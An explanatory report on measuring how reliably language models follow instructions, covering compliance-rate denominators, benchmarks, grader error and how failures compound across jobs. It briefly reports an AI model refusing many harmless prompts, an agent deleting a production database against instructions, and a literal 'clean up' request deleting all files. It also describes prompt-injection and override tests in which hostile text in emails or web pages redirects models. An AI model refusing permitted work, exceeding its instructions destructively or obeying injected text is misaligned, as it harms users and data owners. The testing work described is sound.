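# How reliably must a language model follow instructions? Setting thresholds for drafting, coding agents and medical triage

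## What it means for a model to follow an instruction reliably

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and people control it mostly through written instructions. An insurer tells its chatbot not to quote a price before it has the customer's postcode, or a novelist asks for a synopsis under 300 words. The model usually complies, but not always. Steering reliability is how dependably a model follows its written instructions across the conditions in which people use it. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds tests for AI systems, defines AI reliability similarly and asks whether 80 percent would be enough for a life-critical system. Answering that requires knowing what the 80 percent is a percentage of.

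Steering here means only giving a model written instructions. Researchers also use the word for changing a model's internal computations while it runs, for instance by editing its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a small model had a standing instruction to answer only in French, and 31 percent of its long outputs stayed fully in French. Strengthening the model's internal attention to the instruction, without changing the wording, raised that to 94 percent. Most companies that rent a model from a vendor cannot make such internal changes.

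### Where instructions come from

A model gets its first instructions in training, before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, ranks all instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come next; OpenAI sets these too, but can vary them by product or by the user's age. Instructions from the company that builds a product on the model rank third, and the user's rank fourth. Guidelines come last, as defaults that context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. Text from a web page or a software tool has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some.

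The company that deploys a model usually instructs it through a system prompt, which is text the model receives before each conversation. Lawfare quotes one in which Anthropic tells its model Claude Opus 4.5 to leave out bullet points, headers and bold type whenever a person asks for minimal formatting.

Coding tools also take instructions from project files. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a plain text format for such files, with entries such as build commands, test commands and "Single quotes, no semicolons". Under its conventions, the file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence over other files, and the user's chat messages override them all. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads a similar file named CLAUDE.md. An organisation, a team and an individual can each keep one, and the tool joins them end to end. Anthropic warns in its documentation that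 if two rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

### Why a model follows them only with some probability

None of this text controls a model as a line of code controls an ordinary program. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the mechanics. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every candidate token v it computes a score z(v) from the text so far, and turns the scores into probabilities:

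P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the chance of compliance is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that satisfy the instruction. An instruction shifts the scores because it is part of the text so far. But the exponential of any finite score is positive, so the formula never gives a forbidden continuation a probability of exactly zero. Many services discard the least likely tokens before the draw, which removes far-fetched violations but not plausible ones.

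Even when operators switch off the random draw and always take the top-scoring token, replies are not repeatable in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting, produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The replies differed because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on load, and batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. Once the researchers removed the dependence on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

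A model that gives the same reply every time can still be wrong, and small changes in wording can affect whether it follows an instruction. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) took 48 prompts that set a length, and varied only the relation (at least, at most, around) and the number of words, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Models did not handle the resulting 10,944 near-identical prompts consistently. Because a company cannot foresee which wording its users will choose, the outcome is a matter of chance from its point of view, even if the model is fully deterministic.

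Training also leaves gaps between a model's behaviour and its developer's rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models fall short of the Spec. Training can lag behind the newest rules, or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. It cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) likewise acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

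A single trial can be misleading. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) gave a coding agent the same tasks with and without a twelve-line project file. After one run of each, the file seemed to make the agent 44 percent slower on the harder task, but after five runs of each, the median run was faster with the file on both tasks.

### The compliance rate and its denominators

The compliance rate is the share of occasions on which the model followed an instruction, out of all the occasions on which that instruction applied:

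compliance rate = (occasions on which the instruction applied and the model followed it) / (occasions on which the instruction applied)

The violation rate is one minus this.

Whether an instruction applied depends on the other instructions and on the situation. Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction does not apply if it conflicts with one of higher authority or if a later one at the same level replaces it. A chatbot that refuses a user's request because its system prompt forbids it has therefore committed no violation. A conditional instruction applies only when its condition holds, so "ask before deleting a file" does not apply to a job with nothing to delete. Not every published figure excludes cases where the instruction did not apply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines compliance for agents (systems that act through software tools)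 as the share of all tasks without a violation. A task in which the agent had no chance to break a rule counts as a success, so a tester could raise the score by adding such tasks.

Measured reliability also depends on what is counted. Suppose a service gives a million responses a day, and 99 percent of them contain no violation. Suppose also that each faulty response breaks just one instruction, that five instructions apply to every response, and that each of 100,000 users submits one job a day that takes ten responses.

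| Counted per | What the same behaviour looks like |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 99.8% followed (10,000 violations in 5 million occasions) |
| Response | 99% free of violations |
| Job | 90% to 99% free of violations, depending on how they cluster |
| User | about 37 violations a year for the average user |
| Day | 10,000 violations |
| Year | 3.65 million violations |

The vendor can truthfully advertise 99.8 percent compliance, even though the average user meets a violation every ten days and a regulator counting violations over the year finds millions. The share of jobs with a fault is a range because it depends on how the violations cluster. If the 10,000 violations fall in 10,000 different jobs, a tenth of the jobs have a fault, but if each affected job has ten violations, only one job in a hundred does.

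The gap between the top two rows grows with the number of instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that when 80 rules applied at once, no response from any of five models followed them all. A million responses a day is also a modest volume. ChatGPT alone handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and at that volume a 99 percent rate would leave 25 million faulty responses a day.

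A compliance rate counts a misplaced heading and a deleted customer record the same. Whichever denominator it uses, it doesn't measure severity, which is how much harm a violation does. Rabanser and colleagues score severity separately. They take only the tasks with a violation, grade the worst violation in each as low, medium or high, and average the grades.

### Disobedience, inability and bad instructions

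A violation rate should count only disobedience, though the owner may be equally unhappy with other bad outcomes. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues list, an AI assistant from the software company Replit disobeyed its instructions by deleting a production database, the live database that a running service depends on. A coding agent that keeps every rule but writes a repair that doesn't work has failed because it lacked the ability. An agent that empties the wrong folder because its user named the wrong folder has followed its instruction.

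OpenAI makes a related distinction between misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. One of its examples is hard to classify because an assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files, which satisfies the request if it is read literally. OpenAI's rules cover the intent of an instruction as well as its wording. A compliance rate should do the same, or it will count destructive literal readings as successes.

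If a user asks for exactly 400 words and gets 431, the text alone does not show whether the model ignored the instruction or could not follow it. A tester can find out by giving the instruction alone, on an easy subject. If the model hits the count there and misses it only when twenty other rules are present, it has the ability, and fewer or clearer instructions may help. If it misses in both cases, the remedy is a better model or a word counter. The *Model Spec* also asks a model that cannot carry out an instruction to say so and do the rest, so a silent miss breaks a further rule.

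Obeying a bad instruction raises a model's compliance rate, which is one reason not to treat the rate as a measure of safety. But instructions that an attacker hides in a web page have no authority, so a model that acts on them is disobeying the people it should obey. MLCommons's testing scheme separates ordinary use from attack. A model may follow a rule in ordinary use but break it under attack, so its compliance rate on ordinary traffic is little guide to how it behaves under attack.

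### Preferences, requirements and prohibitions

How much a violation matters depends partly on the kind of instruction. Preferences concern tone, length and style. A model can miss them by a little or a lot, and the usual result is annoyance. Requirements fix a format or procedure, such as a reply that another program must be able to read. Anthropic gives the example "Run npm test before committing", which tells an agent to test code before it records a change. The output either meets a requirement or doesn't, and software can often check. Prohibitions rule out an act altogether, such as deleting or disclosing data. One breach is enough to do the damage, even if the model has always complied before. OpenAI similarly divides its own rules into hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, and defaults for tone, depth and format, which users can change.

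Whether an instruction is a preference or a requirement depends on what depends on the model following it, not on its wording. "Answer only in French" is a preference when it comes from a student who wants practice, but the same words are a requirement for a public office with a legal duty to reply in French.

Prohibitions are also harder to measure. In Griffiths's trials, the agent never touched the off-limits files, with or without the project file, so its perfect record is no evidence that the instruction had any effect. Measuring how reliably a model follows a prohibition requires cases where it might otherwise have done what was forbidden, and ordinary use may provide few of them.

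Some prohibitions can be enforced rules, meaning that software outside the model applies them, for example by denying the model a permission, so they don't depend on its obedience. Permission settings can't enforce other instructions, such as a request to make a letter sound friendlier. Anthropic's documentation tells organisations to block commands and file paths through such settings, and to keep CLAUDE.md for guidance such as code style, because the model reads that file with "no guarantee of strict compliance".

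### Three uses

The same violation rate can be trivial in one product and intolerable in another. Three uses cover most of the range.

A drafting assistant writes or revises emails, reports and letters. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and that writing is among the leading uses. According to National Review's report on a study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, writing made up 40 percent of work-related messages in June 2025, and about two-thirds of all writing messages asked for changes to text the user had supplied. The user is therefore the first to see the output and often knows the original well. Every change can be undone until the user sends the draft. Errors mostly waste the user's time, though one the user misses, such as a changed figure, reaches the recipient.

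A coding agent with write access can change files and run commands. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on the code-hosting site GitHub has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code asks a person to approve each action by default, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users who have run 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. In those sessions, the agent can run a command before anyone has read it. Experienced users interrupt more often than beginners, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, so many of them are still watching.

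Most of what a coding agent does is easy to reverse because version control software keeps a project's history and can restore earlier versions of its files. But it can't restore a database that nobody backed up or make a leaked password secret again. In a sample of nearly a million actions by all kinds of agents, Anthropic judged 0.8 percent irreversible, or about 8,000 actions. Small failures waste the developer's time, while large ones harm the employer and customers who never chose to use an agent.

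A medical triage chatbot tells people how urgently they need care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives this advice directly to the public. The patient sees the output first, often with no clinician present. An expert quoted in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes language models as patients' "first stop" for medical advice. Doctors get involved later, if at all. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports that England's chief medical officer has warned that general practitioners increasingly begin consultations by correcting wrong information from AI. Whether anyone can correct bad advice in time depends on the illness. An unnecessary trip to the emergency department takes up a patient's evening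 and lengthens the queue for others, but someone having a heart attack who is told it can wait until Monday may die. Patients are poorly placed to notice that the advice is wrong.

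## How often current models fail to follow instructions

Most figures on how often models break instructions come from benchmarks, fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring each response. A single model's scores can range from near-perfect to below 50%, depending on the kinds of instruction tested and whether one missed instruction fails the whole response.

### How testers score a response

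The easiest way to check whether a model followed an instruction is with a short program. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues published IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that use 25 types of instruction code can verify, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. One prompt asks for "a blog post about the best way to get a good night's sleep" of at least 400 words. The program counts the words in the response and checks that there are at least 400. It doesn't assess the quality of the text, so 400 words of nonsense would pass. When a prompt has several constraints, the strict version of the score requires the response to meet all of them.

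Testers can't use code to check whether a response is polite or stays on topic, so they write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, and have another language model grade the response against it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several such tests. In one, AdvancedIF, experts wrote 1,645 conversations with up to 20 criteria each, and a response passes only if the grader finds that it meets every criterion. GPT-5's responses passed 77.9 percent of the time.

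Neither method by itself shows whether a model follows the instruction with more authority when two conflict. Testers check this by giving the model conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that forbids a word and a user message that asks for it, and seeing which one it obeys.

### The same request in ten versions

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* extended IFEval into a harder test called IFEval++. Each of the 541 cases has ten prompts, the original and nine variants. Three variants rephrase the original, and three add a compatible extra instruction that the program doesn't score. The last three change the task or a detail, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". For a case with k prompts, the score is

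reliable@k = 1 if all k responses pass, and 0 otherwise.

The overall score is the average over all cases. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts.

In a test of 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open, GPT-5 did best. It scored 95.9 percent on the original prompts and 78.4 percent when it had to pass all ten versions of a prompt, a loss of 18.3 percent of its original score. Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model, fell from 92.1 to 71.0 percent, and the weakest model lost 61.8 percent of its original score.

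The pass rate necessarily falls when ten responses have to pass instead of one. If GPT-5 had failed each prompt independently 4.1 percent of the time, only about 66 percent of cases would have passed all ten. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster in certain cases. Even so, GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one variant in 17.5 percent of cases, so testing only the original wording would have missed these failures. Rewording a prompt also exposes more failures than repeating it. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten runs on 85.6 percent of prompts when the wording stayed the same.

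In further trials on IFEval++, a system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions better did not improve its score, and some prompts that gave it a persona lowered the score by up to 8.2 percent.

All 46 models date from 2025 or earlier. Scores for 2026 models come from other tests, most of which put many instructions in one prompt.

### Many instructions in one prompt

An IFEval prompt contains at most three instructions, while a company's system prompt may contain dozens. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 required words. When 500 words were required, the best of 20 models included 68 percent of them. According to Kutomanov's review, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain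 number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy at a steady rate.

Newer models do far better on this test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI. Arize first roughly reproduced the 2025 results on three of the original models. Several newer models then scored so close to 100 percent on a list of 500 words that Arize had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half the words on a list of 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half on a list of 5,000, not counting the many prompts it refused, apparently because combinations of harmless words set off a safety filter.

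*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints and used code to check whether the models met them. GPT-5.5 did best, satisfying 79.8 percent of individual constraints and every constraint in 64.2 percent of prompts. But once a prompt had seven constraints, it satisfied all of them less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

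The two results are compatible. A report that includes 99 percent of 5,000 requested words still omits 50, so it would fail a test that required all of them. Including a word is also easy, because the model can put it anywhere and only has to do it once. Vasileva's constraints include avoiding a letter throughout, making every sentence longer than the last, and writing a sentence that correctly states its own word count. Few users ask for such things, so the failure rates probably overstate how often models fail to follow an ordinary system prompt.

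The decline in pass rates as constraints are added will probably generalize better than the rates themselves. Across the 15 models in Vasileva's study, the pass rate on individual constraints fell from 72 percent with one constraint to 41 percent with eight, with each added constraint reducing it to about 92 percent of its previous level. Models satisfied all eight constraints only 5.7 percent of the time.

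The rules in *Prompt Design at Scale* were more ordinary. Every prompt asked for a short essay with a set word range, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and no exclamation marks. The remaining rules named words to include or avoid. The table gives the share of responses that followed every rule.

| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
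| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

Sonnet 5's result at 40 rules is what one would expect if the model followed each rule about 96.5 percent of the time and its failures were independent.

Researchers disagree about why adding instructions reduces compliance so much. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes this to interference between instructions. In its main example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and obeyed the one to reply in JSON, a data format for other programs to read. This made four of the others impossible to follow, because they depended on text formatting or letter case. Vasileva found little interference. Whether a model failed one constraint was almost unrelated to whether it failed another, except where both depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. But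 Vasileva's software removed incompatible combinations before testing, and a system prompt that several departments have added to over a year gets no such check. A company with such a prompt should probably expect both conflicts between instructions and unrelated failures on individual ones. Removing contradictions fixes only the conflicts, and Vasileva found no arrangement of constraints that reduced the other failures.

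Other remedies gave modest gains at best. In Vasileva's trials, asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, let it handle at most one or two more constraints. When *Prompt Design at Scale* moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, Claude Haiku's compliance rate rose by 6.6 points and Gemini Flash's fell by 8.7, so a layout that helps one model may hurt another.

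Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test included in Kutomanov's review, models had to keep following constraints for 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11 percent with a single constraint and by more than 38 percent with several.

### Instructions in conflict

In all these tests, the user wants the model to comply. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) tests what happens when a person or a piece of text gives the model a conflicting instruction. It has 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without one. The three researchers, who work at the AI security company HiddenLayer, ran each scenario five times on 32 model configurations.

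In one part of the test, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. Some requests do this openly and others indirectly, such as by asking for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt bans the word "example". In the other part, the user's request is harmless, but an email, web page or file that the model reads through a tool contains a hostile instruction. A model passes if it follows the higher-ranking requirement. Refusing can count as a pass if the requirement is a prohibition, but an empty reply always fails.

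On average, models passed 84.6 percent of scenarios where the system and user conflicted, and 69.6 percent of those where the user and tool content conflicted. Without a conflict, they passed 96.6 and 98.3 percent, respectively. The conflict figures don't estimate how often models disobey in ordinary use, because they exclude scenarios without a conflict and give every category of requirement equal weight, however common it is in practice.

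Individual models vary widely around these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every tool scenario, while Qwen 3 235B passed 5.4 percent. The same model can also do well in one part and much worse in the other. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 percent in conflicts with users and 61.2 percent in conflicts with tool content. Buyers therefore need the figure for the specific model and the kind of conflict they expect.

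Wording makes a large difference here, although general encouragement failed on IFEval++. When the system prompt stated its rule plainly, models withstood 78.3 percent of users' direct requests to break it. Adding clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore override attempts raised this to 93.2 percent, cutting violations by more than two-thirds. The average dropped to 85.0 percent with a stricter version that also prescribed the exact refusal, but models then had to satisfy two requirements to pass.

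A model could do well on such a test by refusing everything. McCauley and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 passing responses to tool scenarios. Their grader judged that 79 percent completed the user's task fully and another 17 percent substantially, so most of the resistance did not interfere with the work.

### Errors in the measurement

Errors in a benchmark, including faulty test items, affect its compliance scores. One IFEval prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but its check passed only responses with fewer than six. Another told the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to use no commas. If six of the 541 prompts had such faults, even a perfect model could score no higher than 98.9 percent. Before testing models, the IFEval++ team repaired the faulty items it found.

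Other items are sound but unlike anything users ask for. *LiveBench* (2024) dropped 9 of IFEval's 25 instruction types as unrepresentative of real use. It also had models work on newspaper articles, which is closer to what a drafting assistant does than writing a riddle in capital letters.

Models used as graders also make errors. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models grade 320 texts from human resources tasks, 90 times each. The models repeated their earlier verdicts more than 99 percent of the time, although one small model did so only 88.6 percent of the time on a rule with several parts. The models' reasons often changed, however. When they checked a 200-word limit, the word count they gave most often for a text appeared in only 19 percent of runs on average. A wrong count can reverse the verdict on a text near the limit, but not on one far below it.

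A grader that gives consistent scores can still be lenient. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which the success rate was 65.7 percent when a model graded the responses and 21.3 percent when code did.

Even a good grader is too blunt for a high threshold. Suppose it gets 2 percent of its verdicts wrong, whether the response complied or not. Then

measured rate = 0.98 × true rate + 0.02 × (1 − true rate).

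For 100,000 responses this gives:

| True compliance rate | Measured rate | Responses flagged as violations | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% | 2,000 | none |
| 99.9% | 97.9% | 2,096 | 98 (5%) |
| 99% | 97.0% | 2,960 | 980 (33%) |
| 98% | 96.1% | 3,920 | 1,960 (50%) |

A perfect model scores 98 percent, so no model could be expected to reach a threshold of 99 percent. A model that breaks one instruction in a thousand scores only a tenth of a point lower than a perfect one.

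The tester can solve the equation for the true rate only if the grader's error rate is known precisely. If the measured rate is 97.5 percent, the true rate is 99.0 percent with a grader error rate of 1.5 percent, 99.5 percent with an error rate of 2 percent, and 100 percent with an error rate of 2.5 percent. If the grader's error rate is uncertain by half a point either way, the tester therefore can't distinguish a flawless model from one that breaks one instruction in a hundred. Mistakes that all go one way also distort the result, since a lenient grader can give a 97 percent model a score of 99 percent.

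Having people review the flagged responses removes the false alarms. In the second row of the table, they would read 2,096 responses to find 98 violations, and would never see the two that the grader missed. Comparing the grader's labels with human labels beforehand also helps, but requires a large sample. McCauley and colleagues' grader matched human labels on all 300 responses they checked, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. Shergadwala advises using code to check whatever it can, and keeping model graders for matters such as tone.

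### Which instructions fail most

Models are worst at following instructions they must track throughout a response. The next table averages the IFEval++ results of six strong models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Instruction | Average pass rate | All ten versions pass |
|---|---|---|
| Include a title | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| Use no commas | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| Avoid certain words | 94.3% | 69.8% |
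| Keep to a number of words | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| Reply in JSON | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| Keep to a number of sentences | 86.2% | 55.4% |
| Write only in capitals | 79.7% | 38.7% |

Vasileva's results on newer models fit this pattern. As the number of constraints grew, pass rates fell twice as fast for constraints on structure and order as for those on vocabulary. Models often came close, for example by writing 48 words instead of 50, so they had evidently understood the instruction but failed to follow it. The most robust constraint was a ban on a single word, but models still used that word in a tenth of responses on average.

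Adding more rules or a demanding task reduces compliance with some instructions more than with others. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Claude 3.5 kept to a maximum line length in program code 97 percent of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2 percent of the time when there were five others. In a 2026 experiment in Kutomanov's review, compliance with prohibitions hardly fell when the model also had a demanding task to do, while compliance with requirements about the end of a response fell by up to half.

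Models break prohibitions more often when a user pushes against them. In McCauley and colleagues' test, models followed a ban on a specific tool 89.5 percent of the time, but followed a ban on all tools only 53.2 percent of the time. Hostile text in tool content changed the format of the response more often than it caused a leak. Models passed 49.8 percent of the scenarios about format and 80.3 percent of those about disclosure.

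No public benchmark can measure how often a model will break a particular company's instructions, because that depends on the company's rules and its operational profile, the mix of requests it receives. Public tests also favour instructions that are easy to check. Shergadwala left out conditional rules, such as "if the employee is eligible, mention promotion", because a grader with only the output can't check whether the condition held. Many of the most important rules in triage and coding are conditional.

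McCauley and colleagues also state that their categories don't reflect how often real incidents happen or how severe they are. A test of 541 cases is too small to detect rare violations reliably. A model that breaks a rule once in 10,000 occasions has about a 95 percent chance of getting the same score as a model that never breaks it.

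## From one instruction to a whole job

Most jobs involve several instructions, and breaking one can spoil the whole job. The job success rate is the share of jobs in which the model followed every instruction that mattered. It is usually lower than the compliance rate for single instructions. How much lower depends on the number of instructions per job and on whether violations fall in the same jobs or in different ones.

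### Multiplying the rates

Suppose a job has n instructions and the model follows each with probability p. Suppose also that the instructions are independent, so that breaking one makes the model neither more nor less likely to break another. The model follows the first instruction in a share p of jobs. In a share p of those it also follows the second, so it follows both in p × p of all jobs. Carrying on through all n instructions gives

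job success rate = p^n.

| Compliance rate per instruction | 10 instructions | 20 instructions | 50 instructions | 100 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same rule for chains of reasoning steps and adds a bound. If v is the violation rate and n is the number of instructions, the job success rate is at most e^(−vn). A model that breaks one instruction in a hundred therefore has no better than an even chance of completing a job of 70 or more instructions without a violation.

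A buyer usually starts from the other end, with a job success rate S that the product has to reach. Solving for p gives

p = S^(1/n).

For a job with twenty instructions to succeed 99 percent of the time, p must be 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.9995, which allows about one violation per 2,000 instructions. When the target is close to 100 percent, dividing the permitted share of failed jobs by the number of instructions gives approximately the same violation rate. Here that is 1 percent divided by 20, or 0.05 percent, and doubling the number of instructions would halve it.

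The number n counts every occasion on which an instruction applies, so a rule to run the tests before each commit counts twenty times if the agent makes twenty commits. It should exclude instructions whose violation would not spoil the job. The value of p must be measured on prompts with as many instructions as the real one, because compliance with each instruction tends to fall as more are added. If the instructions have different compliance rates, the rates still multiply, and one low rate can limit the success rate of the whole job. Nineteen instructions at 99.95 percent and one at 90 percent give a job success rate of 89 percent, and improving the nineteen could not raise it above 90 percent.

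Coding tests show the same decline. In *SWE-IF* (2025), even the best models followed a single coding instruction less than 90 percent of the time. When a task had three or more instructions, most of the advanced models followed all of them less than half the time.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) checks the formula more closely. Ten coding agents were given 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one, and the agent was not told whether its work had passed the hidden tests. The agents completed 95 percent of requests when they took them one at a time. At that rate, p^n predicts that 36 percent of chains would run without a mistake, and on average 39 percent did. At the end of the chain, 51 percent passed every test, because the agents had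 repaired some earlier mistakes. The hidden tests check whether code works, so these failures include inability as well as disobedience, but both compound in the same way.

### When failures are related

The independence assumption often fails, but *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits on the job success rate that hold without it. The rate can't exceed the lowest compliance rate among the instructions or fall below one minus the sum of their violation rates. For ten instructions at 99 percent each, it must lie between 90 and 99 percent. Independence gives 90.4 percent. When violations are rare, assuming independence is close to assuming the worst case. The lower limit also means that twenty instructions at the 99.95 percent target give at least 99 percent job success, however the violations are related.

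Violations tend to cluster, so more jobs are completed without any than p^n predicts. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested this on 14 models. If violations were independent, a model that satisfies a share q of single constraints would pass about q^2 of tasks with two constraints and q^3 of tasks with three. Every model did better than this, on average by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 points with three. The paper's explanation is that some tasks make every constraint in them hard to meet.

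Averaging can produce a much larger discrepancy. In Vasileva's trials with eight constraints, the compliance rate of 41 percent predicts that models would meet all eight only 0.08 percent of the time (0.41^8), about a seventieth of the actual 5.7 percent. This is probably at least partly because the 41 percent averages 15 models of very different ability. If one model meets 90 percent of constraints and another 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, and squaring that predicts that they will meet both of two constraints 25 percent of the time. But the first model would meet both 81 percent of the time and the second 1 percent, for an average of 41 percent. The same thing happens when an average mixes easy requests with hard ones, so raising a vendor's overall compliance rate to a power is a poor way to predict how often a model will meet every constraint.

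A tester can avoid the assumption by measuring whole jobs directly. *When Instructions Multiply* fitted a curve to predict how often a model follows every instruction in a prompt from the number of instructions alone. A curve fitted to prompts with up to nine instructions predicted the success rate at ten with an average error of about 3 percentage points. Samples of 500 writing prompts and 300 coding prompts were enough to fit it.

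How failures are related also affects what anyone can do about them. Suppose one model follows each of ten instructions 90 percent of the time, failing at random, and another always follows nine of them and never follows the tenth. Both have a compliance rate of 90 percent. If we pick one of the ten instructions at random and repeat it ten times, the first model follows it every time with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The second does so with probability 90 percent, because it always follows nine of the ten instructions.

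The ranking reverses for a job that requires following all ten instructions. The erratic model completes 35 percent of such jobs and the model with the blind spot completes none.

Even so, the model with the blind spot is easier to manage. The developer can find the blind spot by trying each instruction once, then reword the instruction, enforce it with software, hand that step to a person, or avoid giving the model jobs that need it. After that, every job succeeds. The erratic model's failures are spread across all the instructions, so the developer has nothing in particular to fix and somebody has to check every output. Rabanser and colleagues make the same argument about an agent that succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, which they consider far more manageable if it is always the same 60 percent. The advantage depends on someone having found the blind spot. If the tenth instruction is a ban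 on deleting customer records and nobody tested it, the model with the blind spot is more dangerous than the erratic one.

Related failures can also affect many users at once. Suppose 10,000 people each give a model one job a day, and 1 percent of jobs fail. If the failures are independent, about 100 people have a failed job on a typical day, and the number is rarely outside 80 to 120. If the failures share a cause, such as a faulty model update, every job could succeed for 99 days and all 10,000 could fail on the hundredth. The average is the same, but a support team used to about 100 complaints a day couldn't handle 10,000 at once.

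Buying a second model from another vendor gives less protection than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. In Cuadron and Gupta's trials, on the first attempt, all ten agents failed 16 percent of the chains (about 45) and all ten completed another 16 percent. If the agents had failed independently, the expected number of chains in each group would have been less than one.

Mistakes within a job can be related too. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's trials failed about twice as often when a request built on broken code. Some of that is because harder requests come in runs, but the agents still failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' own code. A job that has gone wrong once is therefore likely to go wrong again. The share of flawless chains is unaffected, because they contain no mistake to build on.

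### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeating one task raises the same arithmetic, and researchers use two measures for it. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

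At p = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.99 percent and pass^4 is 66 percent. (The reliable@k score used with IFEval++ resembles pass^k, but the attempts use different wordings.)

Testers estimate both from a fixed number of runs. If c of m runs succeeded, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose five of six runs succeeded. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them avoid the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 percent. Every choice of four includes a success, so pass@4 is 100 percent. The final score averages these figures over all tasks.

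*Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, shows how much pass@k and pass^k can differ. Each agent attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. In one setting, the models labelled Sol and Grok each solved 20 tasks at least once, a pass@8 of 80 percent. Sol solved eight tasks on all eight attempts and Grok solved one, so their pass^8 scores were 32 and 4 percent. According to the paper, pass^k forecasts future runs only if those runs are independent and the setup stays the same.

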